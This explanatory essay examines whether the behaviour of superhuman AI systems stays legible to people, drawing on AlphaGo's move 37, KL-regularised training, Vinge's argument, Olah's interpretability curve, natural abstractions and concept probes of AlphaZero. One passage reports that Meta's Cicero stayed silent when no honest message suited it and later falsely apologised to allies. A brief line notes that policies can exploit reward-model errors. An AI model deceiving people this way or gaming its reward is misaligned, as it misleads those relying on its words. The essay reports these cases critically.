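# Does Learned Behaviour Stay Legible to People as AI Systems Improve?

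## What it means for an AI system's behaviour to be legible

The behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is legible when a competent person can predict it, follow it with the help of an explanation, or check that it is correct. Legibility is in question mainly for systems whose developers train them to win or to be correct rather than to resemble people. Such systems can become superhuman, meaning better than the best people at a stated task, and can keep improving after that. Drift is a change away from legible behaviour as training or scale increases. Whether a system has drifted depends partly on what one measures, as a single move in a game of Go illustrates.

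### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that Go players learn from an early age to use shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

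Silver remembers players wondering whether AlphaGo's human operator had made a mistake, and Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported suspicions of a glitch. Michael Redmond, a professional commenting on the live broadcast, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, according to a viewer in the LessWrong forum discussion *what was so great about move 37*. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, as Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. After the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. That estimate came from AlphaGo's own data, since part of the program was a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players.

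People came to understand the shoulder hit in stages. The day after the game, Kierulf's *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (2016) connected it to an oddly timed forcing move at 15 and its follow-up at 29, two stones that the shoulder hit made useful. In September DeepMind published commentaries by three professionals who had studied the games together with AlphaGo's assessments, as the American Go E-Journal reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a stronger program, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo's main developer wrote in the LessWrong discussion that a recent version of its network gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any look-ahead.

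The developer also thinks the move's reputation is somewhat inflated. Both players had other options that were about equally good, and the evaluation of the position hardly changed over those few moves. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called it the critical move that helped AlphaGo to win. The later analysis is better evidence of the move's importance because it relies on stronger programs than the one that played the game. Move 37 was a good move that was very different from how people usually play, but it probably did not decide the game.

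### Four separate questions

The legibility of an AI system's move involves four questions, each with its own kind of test: prediction (would a person have chosen or predicted the move?), representation (does the network represent the ideas that people use?), explanation (can a person learn the reason for the move afterwards?) and checking (can a person check that the move is good without knowing the reason?).

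To measure how predictable a system is to people, researchers can count how often its choices match recorded human ones, which gives the move-matching accuracy, or ask people to forecast what it will do. The two measures can differ, because a person may foresee a move that he would never play himself. Dharna and colleagues give an example from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of the game without talking, tended to open as Germany with fleets where people build armies, which left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, can explain the plan, its risk and why it worked (most French players did not see a Germany full of fleets as a threat). He suspects that copying the opening could raise his own average, but he will not play it in full because he hates the idea of throwing away a game that he would otherwise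 do well in.

The standard tool for testing representation is the concept probe. Researchers record a network's internal activity on many Go positions, label each position for a human concept, such as whether a group of stones is safe, and train a simple model to recover the label from the activity. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it to choose a move. A network could even represent every concept in a Go textbook and combine them in ways that no textbook recommends, in which case it would fail the test of prediction despite passing the test of representation.

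Testing whether behaviour can be explained takes a teaching experiment, which checks whether people given the reasons or worked examples do better on new positions than people given no such help. Asking people whether they feel they understand is a much weaker test. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could usefully explain move 37 in words. The variations that follow from it are simple enough, but judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves is hard and relies mostly on intuition.

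People need a standard outside the system to check its behaviour, such as the final score, repeated play from the same position, a stronger program or a formal proof checker. AlphaGo's victory in the second game is weak evidence that move 37 was good, since more than 170 moves followed it. KataGo's agreement is better evidence, but relying on it means trusting another program whose evaluations people cannot fully follow.

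Another AlphaGo novelty was to invade a corner early at the point three lines in from both edges. Players had long considered this a mistake, because the textbook sequence secures the corner but gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, explain the move in terms any club player knows: AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges, and so took the territory while giving up only moderate influence. Yet six months later, Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) described professionals who were trying the invasion without clearly consistent wins, perhaps because they did not know how best to follow it up. Recognising the move and having access to a reason for it were apparently not enough for them to use it well.

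### Michie's three criteria

In 1988, the British AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three kinds of machine learning. Weak machine learning requires only that a system use data to perform better on later data. Strong machine learning also requires the system to communicate what it has learned in explicit symbolic form, such as rules. Ultra-strong machine learning further requires that people be able to use what the system communicates to improve their own performance.

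AlphaGo met only the weak criterion. It produced moves and estimates of the chance of winning, and two people, Lucas Baker and Fan Hui, explained the corner invasion. Michie's criteria are ordered, but human learning does not always follow that order. KataGo's developer believes that professionals' intuitions have changed since 2016 mostly because they have practised with programs, and much less because of reasons that anyone could state. If so, a system that explains nothing can still improve people's performance, and researchers have to measure that improvement separately from the explanation.

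### Human-like behaviour and interpretable internals

Zijlstra's account of Diplodocus shows that behaviour can be legible without being human-like. Cicero, Meta's program for the full game of Diplomacy, is the opposite case. It negotiated in ordinary language, and a filter discarded any message that would have hurt its position. When Cicero was about to do something that an ally would dislike, the filter often rejected every honest candidate message, so Cicero sent nothing. In the next round it often apologised for not seeing the ally's message in time. Zijlstra reports that players frequently accepted this as an understandable mistake. The apology was human-like, but it misled players about why Cicero had been silent.

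Rarity is also a poor guide to whether a move is legible. Google gave the same chance of 1 in 10,000 to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. A low probability under a model of human play means that people seldom choose a move, but they may still be able to follow it.

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a network, and its findings may or may not help someone who wants to understand the behaviour. The figure of 25 per cent for move 37, for example, is a fact about KataGo's internals. It shows that the move comes from the network's first impression and not from deep calculation, but a Go player can't learn from it why the move is good. Kierulf made some sense of the move without access to the network. Many explanation methods replace a network with a simpler model, or trace which inputs drove a given output. A review of such methods for game-playing and similar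 systems had concluded that a well-presented explanation makes a system's behaviour predictable. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) object that this assumes an expert who can already judge the right action, and that making move 37 predictable would be far harder. They also think a simplified model is unlikely to preserve a superhuman strategy. Their position paper reports no experiment, but the assumption they identify plainly fails for move 37.

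### Legible to whom

How legible a system's behaviour is depends on the observer and on the time and tools the observer has. Lee had a running clock, while the three professionals who wrote the commentaries had months and AlphaGo's own evaluations. One amateur in the LessWrong discussion says that some opening variations have vanished from games at his level because players have heard that they are bad, though they lack the skill to see why. He also suggests that calling a program's style "alien" just means that the speaker does not yet understand why the moves are good.

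That view, that legibility can return as people learn, has some support, since some of AlphaGo's ideas have become ordinary among professionals. But people can study hard and still be surprised. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, trains with AI for more than ten hours a day, and his moves match AI suggestions 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent. In July 2026 he played KataGo with a two-stone head start. He said afterwards, in Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), that the third move of the first game took him completely by surprise and undid his preparation.

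### How the systems work

A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo uses one neural network, the policy network, as its policy and another, the value network, to predict the winner from the current position. Search combines the two by looking ahead. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the general design, a search function plus a function that scores positions, back to the earliest days of computer chess. AlphaGo's version, Monte Carlo tree search, samples possible continuations rather than trying them all. Each sample follows moves that the policy rates highly or that did well in earlier samples, until it reaches a new position. The program scores that position and averages the score back along the path. After many samples, it plays the move it has explored most, which can be one that the policy initially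 gave a very low probability. Researchers studying what a system "chooses" therefore have to specify whether they mean the raw policy or the move after search.

Knowing what a system optimises can make otherwise baffling behaviour easy to follow. Developers can train a policy on human examples, which rewards the network for giving high probability to what a person did, or on outcomes, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards whatever led to success. In Go, the only outcome rewarded is the win or loss at the end. AlphaGo began with expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself (self-play). Because its training gave no extra reward for a large margin, it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty. Late in the second game it played moves that looked like plain errors to commentators, and one professional,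 An Younggil, suggested they were a sign that it already rated the game as won.

Researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training, to see how its behaviour changes. Silver describes how the play of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, changed over 40 days of training. It discovered the standard corner sequences that people play, and later dropped some of them in favour of its own.

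To relate changes of this kind to playing strength, researchers use Elo ratings. If players A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)).

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 points about 0.91. The rating depends only on results, so players with equal ratings may have entirely different styles.

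Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no final score. For these, developers collect human judgements, usually choices between two outputs, and train a reward model to predict them. The model gives each output a score, and usually, as in Elo ratings, the predicted probability that a person prefers one output to another depends on the difference between their scores. The reward model then scores new outputs during training, in place of people. If developers build it from judgements of an early version of the system and apply it unchanged to later ones, it becomes a fixed safeguard, and its scores may be less reliable on outputs unlike those that people judged.

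Partly for that reason, developers often penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point, and they measure the distance with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a new policy P and an old policy Q, it is the sum, over all actions a, of

P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)).

As an example, suppose we reduce the position at Move 37 to two actions, "play the shoulder hit" and "play anything else". Let Q be AlphaGo's estimate of human play, with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.9999, and let P be KataGo's network, with 0.25 and 0.75. The first action contributes 0.25 × ln(2,500), or about 1.96, and the second contributes 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.9999), or about −0.22, so the divergence is about 1.74. Swapping P and Q gives only about 0.29, because the measure weights each action by how often the first-named policy takes it. The divergence is therefore large when a new policy often does what the old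 one almost never did, but it can be small when the new policy only gives up an old habit.

KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, but not whether the change makes it less legible. If a Go program switches from one corner opening to its mirror image on an empty board, the divergence may be very large, but no Go player would find the program harder to follow.

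## Theoretical reasons to expect drift, and reasons to expect none

### Training on outcomes

A developer who wants a program to play well and also to play like a person can reward it for good results and penalise it for its KL divergence from human play. Let h(a) be the probability that a person chooses action a, Q(a) the value of the action (in a game, the expected score after playing it) and b the weight of the penalty. The developer then looks for the policy p that maximises

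(sum over all actions a of p(a) × Q(a)) − b × KL(p, h).

The best policy is

p(a) = h(a) × exp(Q(a) / b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy p*. With a little algebra, the quantity to maximise becomes b × ln Z − b × KL(p, p*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no other policy does better than p*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs, with h as the prior and the rewards as the evidence.

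Suppose people choose among three moves. A and B are common, with values of 0.50 and 0.52. C is rare but better, with a value of 0.58.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Chance of matching a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 39% | 1% | 51% |
| Program, b = 0.1 | 54.6% | 43.4% | 2.0% | 50% |
| Program, b = 0.02 | 27.2% | 48.1% | 24.7% | 35% |
| Program, b = 0.01 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 89.5% | 5% |

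For any two moves, the formula multiplies the human odds by exp(difference in value / b). People play move C 60 times less often than move A, but its 0.08 advantage in value outweighs that once b falls below about 0.02. A move with a human probability of 1 in 10,000, like AlphaGo's shoulder hit, needs an advantage of about 9.2 × b over the moves people usually play to be chosen as often. If other moves were about as good, as KataGo's developer thinks, a policy of this form would hardly ever have chosen the shoulder hit.

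When developers train purely on outcomes, there is no penalty for departing from human habits. Training does not discourage a strange move that is slightly better, or favour the familiar move when two are equally good. This produces drift only if people's usual moves are often no better than the alternatives and training finds those alternatives, both of which are true in Go.

But where the popular move is also the best one, the same pressure makes a program more human-like. If we swap the values of A and C in the example, lowering b to 0.01 raises the chance of a match from 51 to 60 per cent. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) observed both effects in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They added Monte Carlo tree search to networks that imitate human players. This search acts much like a KL penalty, but with the two policies in the opposite order, so the formula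 above is not exact for it. One chess network, which imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 on Lichess, picked the human move in 53.2 per cent of positions. Adding a search that stayed fairly close to the network's own preferences raised this to 54.3 per cent, and letting the search stray further from them lowered it to 52.4 per cent. In Go the corresponding figures were 57.8, 58.5 and 57.1 per cent. Some of the settings that improved prediction of human moves also won more than 90 per cent of games against the network alone.

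A penalty for departing from human play also limits how far a policy can drift. Jacob and colleagues prove that, for the algorithm they designed for Diplomacy, the KL divergence from human play cannot in the long run exceed the largest possible reward divided by the weight of the penalty. Better value estimates do not raise this limit, but when the weight is small, the limit is too high to matter much.

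*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula covers training language models on human preferences and on verifiable correctness, and that only the source of the reward differs. People who compare two answers may prefer the one they can follow, so a reward from human preferences can favour legibility, although a policy can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A reward for the correct final answer doesn't favour legibility.

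The argument from outcomes therefore holds where people's choices are poor or arbitrary. It concerns only whether people can predict a move, not whether they can understand it afterwards.

### Vinge's argument

A more general argument applies however developers train a system. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this idea into an argument about prediction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, the online encyclopedia Yudkowsky helped found, explains the argument with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

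If you could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position, you could play those moves yourself and be as good at chess as Deep Blue. So if Deep Blue is better than you, you cannot predict its exact move in every position. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the prediction must be "without machine aid", since anyone with a copy of the program can predict its moves by running it.

The argument is valid, but it only rules out perfect prediction by an unaided person. Someone might foresee 38 of a program's 40 moves in a game and lose because of the other two. The argument doesn't establish how many moves a person will miss, or that the number will grow as the program goes from slightly to vastly superhuman. Unpredictability also isn't a sign of strength. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program may surprise people by searching among options they handle badly, even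 if it is worse than they are overall.

People can still predict the result. Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using the probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves. You would have the same expectations about either program's next move, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but probably stronger than you realised if Deep Blue does. This inference relies on already knowing that Deep Blue is strong and is playing to win, which explains why people who were less sure about AlphaGo suspected a glitch at move 37. It also covers only the system's goal. A person who is certain that a program will win may have no idea what else will happen along the way, though this hardly matters in chess.

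People may understand a move they could not have found themselves, because recognising a good solution is often easier than finding it. *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a case in which recognition fails too. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces. They would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they did not know the physics that makes it work. In Go, by contrast, people know all the rules, so even a move that is hard to explain does not depend on facts they lack.

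The difficulty depends on the domain as well as on the system. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, and that person can follow everything it does. *Strong uncontainability*, another article from the encyclopedia, concludes that no agent can be beyond human recognition in every domain. Vinge's argument gives a reason to expect people to become somewhat less able to predict AI systems in rich domains, but very little reason to expect them to become less able to explain or check what the systems do.

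### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, has a conjecture about the concepts inside a network. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in a forum post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), after long exchanges with Olah. The conjecture takes the form of a graph that plots a model's interpretability against its strength.

Interpretability starts high, because very simple models, such as a linear regression with a few coefficients, are easy to read. It drops for somewhat stronger models, which lack the capacity to express the concepts the task requires and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisper and more like ours, and interpretability rises again. Beyond human performance, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and interpretability falls a second time. Hubinger suspects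 that this second fall occurs only because the graph is drawn for an unaided human observer. He thinks that for an observer with amplified abilities, interpretability could keep rising or level off.

A reader asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero would lie on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate without studying the network, but that it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could still understand them with effort. On his account, the second fall means that useful abstractions gradually take more work to understand, rather than becoming impossible to understand at some point.

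Olah has since warned people not to take the graph too seriously. In a later discussion, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he says he drew it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition. He based it on unsystematic observations of image classifiers. A network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer (no layer between input and output) and very hard to understand if it has one. Large networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, is noticeably clearer, and its stronger successor InceptionV1 is clearer still.

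He also lists other explanations for the trend. The weaker networks may have memorised peculiarities of their training data, which could make their features harder to interpret. They may make more use of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The pattern may also be specific to vision. He suspects a mixture. The choice of explanation matters for drift because only the original one, that weak models cannot express the right concepts, leads naturally to the idea that models beyond human level will express concepts we don't have.

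Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the first dip exists in language models. Researchers have found that tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large ones. The discussion's author replied that this still fits the curve if the language models of the time were all on the first downward slope. That is possible, but unless researchers can independently determine where a model lies on the horizontal axis, almost any result will fit some part of the curve. One commenter suggested that the graph might hold for the total amount of capability people understand, even if the share they understand keeps shrinking.

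In a review of Hubinger's post, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan also questioned whether legibility rises as systems approach human level. Image classifiers appear to use concepts close to ours, he wrote, but nobody had worked out how the networks construct them. He added that a wide enough search for images that strongly activate a single neuron turns up bizarre, unrecognisable ones. Concepts that are easy to understand may still be hard to find, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover familiar human concepts from the wiring of the brain.

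The part of the curve that predicts drift, its second fall, has the least support because none of Olah's examples is a system far beyond human level. Measurements of interpretability across models of different sizes are a better test than impressions of a few image classifiers.

### Natural abstractions

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes a reason why AI systems' concepts might not become alien to people. His hypothesis starts with the claim that, for most physical systems, a small summary contains nearly all the information that matters far away from the system. For example, predicting what a tank of gas will do to an engine requires the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of each molecule. Wentworth then claims that these summaries are roughly the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of minds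 and machines will learn the same ones. If he is right, an AI system can become much better than people at prediction and still think in terms we can translate.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions under which such a translation must exist. In a simple example, two agents watch a biased coin land many times, and each summarises the flips. The first agent's summary mediates between the two halves of the flips, meaning that once you know it, the first half tells you nothing more about the second. The second agent's summary is redundant, meaning that you can work it out from either half alone. The first summary contains all the information that the two halves share, so it determines the second. If both summaries have both properties, each determines the other. With enough flips, the coin's bias satisfies both conditions to a close approximation.

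The result holds however clever either agent is, so it is a real argument against drift. But it guarantees a translation only for parts of the world that have such a summary, and the agents still have to discover which of their terms correspond. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner formally prove several earlier theorems, but they also criticise the research programme for its limited progress and question its relevance to alignment. A reader's comment on Wentworth's proposal, *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, notes that abstractions may be useful without being unique. The existence of rival scientific schools suggests that people themselves can describe the same phenomenon in different ways.

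Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis could be true and still leave room for drift. In Go, for example, "this group of stones is safe" is a good summary in his sense, because a player who knows it can mostly ignore the details of the group when thinking about the rest of the board. Any strong program would probably represent that summary. But a superhuman player may gain its advantage from the details the summary leaves out.

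### Convergence between networks

Wentworth's hypothesis implies that different networks should come to represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening. A network represents an input as a list of numbers, and the lists of two networks can't be compared directly, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network places close together. For each input, they find its nearest neighbours in both networks and calculate the share that the two sets have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, and found that better language models shared more neighbours with better vision models.

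"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the representations in AI systems to become more alike as the systems improve. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, so general systems have less freedom to differ. This is closely related to a principle from earlier work that harder goals have fewer solutions. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

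The agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that they shared, on average, between one and two of each input's ten nearest neighbours. Chance alone would produce about 0.01 for 1,024 picture–caption pairs, according to the formula for unrelated representations in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026). The similarity is real but small, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

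Their argument also covers only systems that perform well on many tasks. They write that a system built for a special purpose may use shortcuts or representations detached from reality, and may even need them to improve further. This exception may apply to a Go program, which has only one purpose. They add that researchers often try to build systems that imitate people, so some of the convergence may reflect the researchers' preferences.

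Even if networks agreed perfectly with each other, people might not be able to follow them. Strong networks could converge on a representation that no human has, and so all drift in the same direction. Huh and colleagues cite evidence of similarity to people, such as language models whose learned distances between colours closely match human perception. But people are already good at seeing colours, so this evidence doesn't show whether the similarity holds on tasks where networks outperform people.

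Critics have since disputed how much convergence there is. Gröger and colleagues showed that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks give higher chance scores on some measures. Deeper networks give higher scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pictures and captions so that they no longer belonged together, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only the part of the original score that exceeded what shuffling usually produced. For a measure that uses all the distances between inputs, the correction reduced the correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude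 that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that these two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. It reports that networks agree across the whole set of inputs when compared by their minimum spanning trees, the shortest set of links that connects every input. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88 per cent of the links two networks share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the earlier evidence of local agreement. They also think Gröger and colleagues may have corrected too much. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, overall similarity still grew with the size of the language model. It is therefore still unclear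 whether networks converge on more than local neighbourhoods.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, raises a more serious objection for legibility. The models' representations agree mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision, and agree most on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Networks with random weights are even more similar to each other than trained ones, so much of the agreement must come from their shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on related philosophical grounds that a high similarity score may reflect a spurious correlation, and that a better test would look at how a system uses its representations in a task. There is little evidence of that kind for systems that act. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes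 that researchers have studied convergence in vision and language but hardly at all in models that predict the effects of actions, which are closer to what a game-playing program needs.

Convergence gives some reason to expect that advanced networks will contain familiar concepts, at least for recognising what is in their inputs, but much less reason to expect that they will make familiar decisions.

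### Moves that the task forces

Decisions may stay familiar for the simpler reason that the task often allows only one good answer. If only one move prevents checkmate, every strong player makes it, however differently they think. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine that contains metal pipes and superconducting cables. Without knowing what the machine is for, we could guess that the pipes are metal to keep their shape and that the cables carry electricity efficiently.

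Some chess results support this. Jacob and colleagues found that search improved their networks' predictions most when the players were stronger than those the networks had learned from. They infer that, as people improve, their play changes in roughly the way that careful search changes a weaker player's choices. At least up to the level of those stronger players, people and programs seem to improve in similar directions.

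The argument becomes weaker past human level. A forced move is legible only if people can see that it is forced, and a superhuman program may find a single good move that no person would consider. Many positions also have several moves of nearly equal value, so the task does not force any one of them, as with AlphaGo's slack moves late in a won game. The expected drift therefore depends on how often a domain leaves a free choice and how often people already find the best answer. Where perfect play is possible, drift away from human choices must also stop at some point, because a program that plays perfectly cannot improve.

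### Patterns that the evidence could show

These arguments predict different patterns as a system improves. A steady decline in legibility past human level would fit the argument from outcomes if stronger programs keep finding better moves that people consider unlikely. Vinge's argument allows such a decline but doesn't require it.

Legibility might instead rise and then fall as systems improve. Olah predicts this for the concepts inside networks, with the peak near human level. Move-matching accuracy could follow a similar curve for a different reason: a weak program plays more like people as it stops blundering, then less like them as it learns to avoid the mistakes they make. A rise and fall in move-matching accuracy would therefore not confirm Olah's explanation.

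If natural abstractions and forced moves account for most learned behaviour, legibility should level off. A program's choices would still differ from ours in some positions, but further training would not add many more such positions. Researchers need checkpoints from well beyond human level to distinguish this plateau from a slow decline, because the two look alike just after a system overtakes people.

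Another possibility is that legibility depends on the training method and has no general relation to strength. Results from Diplomacy played without talking suggest this. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29.1 and 37.8 per cent of human orders. Jacob and colleagues' own program, with a light penalty for departing from human play, scored about 5 per cent higher than the same kind of search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6 per cent more accurately. To test this possibility, researchers would need to compare systems of equal strength trained by different methods. Comparing early and late checkpoints of a single system cannot test it, because the method is the same throughout.

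## Human concepts inside networks during training and at larger scale

Olah's curve predicts that a network's concepts become less familiar once it passes human level, while Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that the familiar ones remain. Testing these predictions requires a superhuman network that never learned from people, with checkpoints from throughout its training. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi, meets both conditions. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in its network from the start of training to the end.

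### How a probe reads a concept

AlphaZero's chess network passes a position through 20 layers. Each layer outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations, with 256 for each square of the board. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every move and an expected result. Each of the 1,000,000 training steps adjusted the network to fit moves and results from its recent games against itself.

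McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any rule that turns a chess position into a number. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers hand-wrote formulas for things like king safety and threats. They programmed another 116 themselves, including yes-or-no concepts such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

They then trained a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. They drew positions from 100,000 human games, ran them through the checkpoint and recorded the layer's activations, z. For a concept with numerical values c, the probe's prediction is

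w · z + b,

which means multiplying each activation by its own weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. To fit the probe, they found the w and b that minimise

(average of (w · z + b − c)²) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights and b).

The first term measures the prediction errors. The second penalises the weights, with strength λ, and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe is sparse and can use only a small share of the activations. A probe this restricted cannot compute the concept by itself, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the calculation.

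For numerical concepts, the score is the coefficient of determination, r², measured on 30,000 positions that played no part in fitting the probe:

r² = 1 − (sum of the squared prediction errors) / (sum of the squared differences between c and its average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. At 0.75, the squared errors are a quarter of what guessing the average would give, so the typical error is half the concept's standard deviation. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy, minus 1. Guessing also scores 0 here, because half the examples are positive and half are negative.

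One control applied the same kind of probe to the raw description of the board, to measure how much the network's processing helps. A network can't add information about a position, but it can make that information easier to extract. A second control replaced the concept with random numbers, to check that the probe could not fit arbitrary labels. The positions and the fitting procedure were the same for every checkpoint, so any change in the score comes from a change in the network.

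### Concepts that appear early and level off

From about 32,000 steps, many concepts became easier to read. The most demanding one was Stockfish 8's total evaluation of the position, which combines all its other terms. Its r² was very low at first and started to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards it was above 0.75 after ten layers. It levelled off at about 128,000 steps and changed little over the remaining 87 per cent of training.

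McGrath and colleagues also used human concepts to predict what game result the network expected. When they used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the piece values came close to the conventional ones after 128,000 training steps. When they used Stockfish's broader terms, material (the total value of a player's pieces) began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. A second training run from a different random start produced very similar results for the concept probes, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one network.

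One of the better-encoded concepts was whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn. Its score rose throughout the network, which suggests that later layers compute the consequences of the opponent's possible moves as well as the player's own.

These results are strong evidence that a system can become superhuman without training on any human games and still contain much of what people know about chess. The plateau is also evidence that a system does not steadily lose human concepts after it overtakes people, at least for a broad evaluation like Stockfish's.

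### Concepts that fade in later layers

However, in well-trained networks, threats, the difference in piece count, and material imbalance were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. Imbalance is a Stockfish term that compares combinations of pieces and, for example, favours two bishops over a bishop and a knight. Since the final layers are closest to the choice of move, it might seem that AlphaZero computes human concepts first and then uses different ones to choose its move.

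McGrath and colleagues offer two less dramatic explanations. The network may use these concepts in an intermediate calculation and then discard them, much as a chess player might count the attackers and defenders of a square, conclude that a capture is safe and forget the count. Or it may keep them in a form that a linear probe can't read. The finding also depends on how the concept is defined. When the difference in material was calculated with a simpler set of fixed piece values, it became easier to read in deeper layers.

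Drift would mean that a concept is harder to read in late checkpoints than in earlier ones. A decline from layer to layer within one network doesn't count, because all the layers belong to the same player at the same strength. The concept that comes closest is imbalance. In their discussion of the probes, McGrath and colleagues say that its r² drops in later layers after about 100,000 training steps, well after many other concepts have appeared. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the same decline as present at all points in training, in which case it is not evidence of drift.

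The later onset, if right, would fit an earlier judgement, based on AlphaZero's games, that the program evaluates imbalance differently from Stockfish 8. Imbalance also contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's expected result. A stronger player may have stopped relying on a rough rule about combinations of pieces, which would be a narrow departure from human concepts.

### AlphaZero's openings and human history

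Similar concepts need not lead to similar choices. In surviving chess games from 1400 to 1800, players nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares. Over the following centuries, players gradually took up other first moves. AlphaZero's network started by giving all 20 first moves about the same probability, then narrowed its choice.

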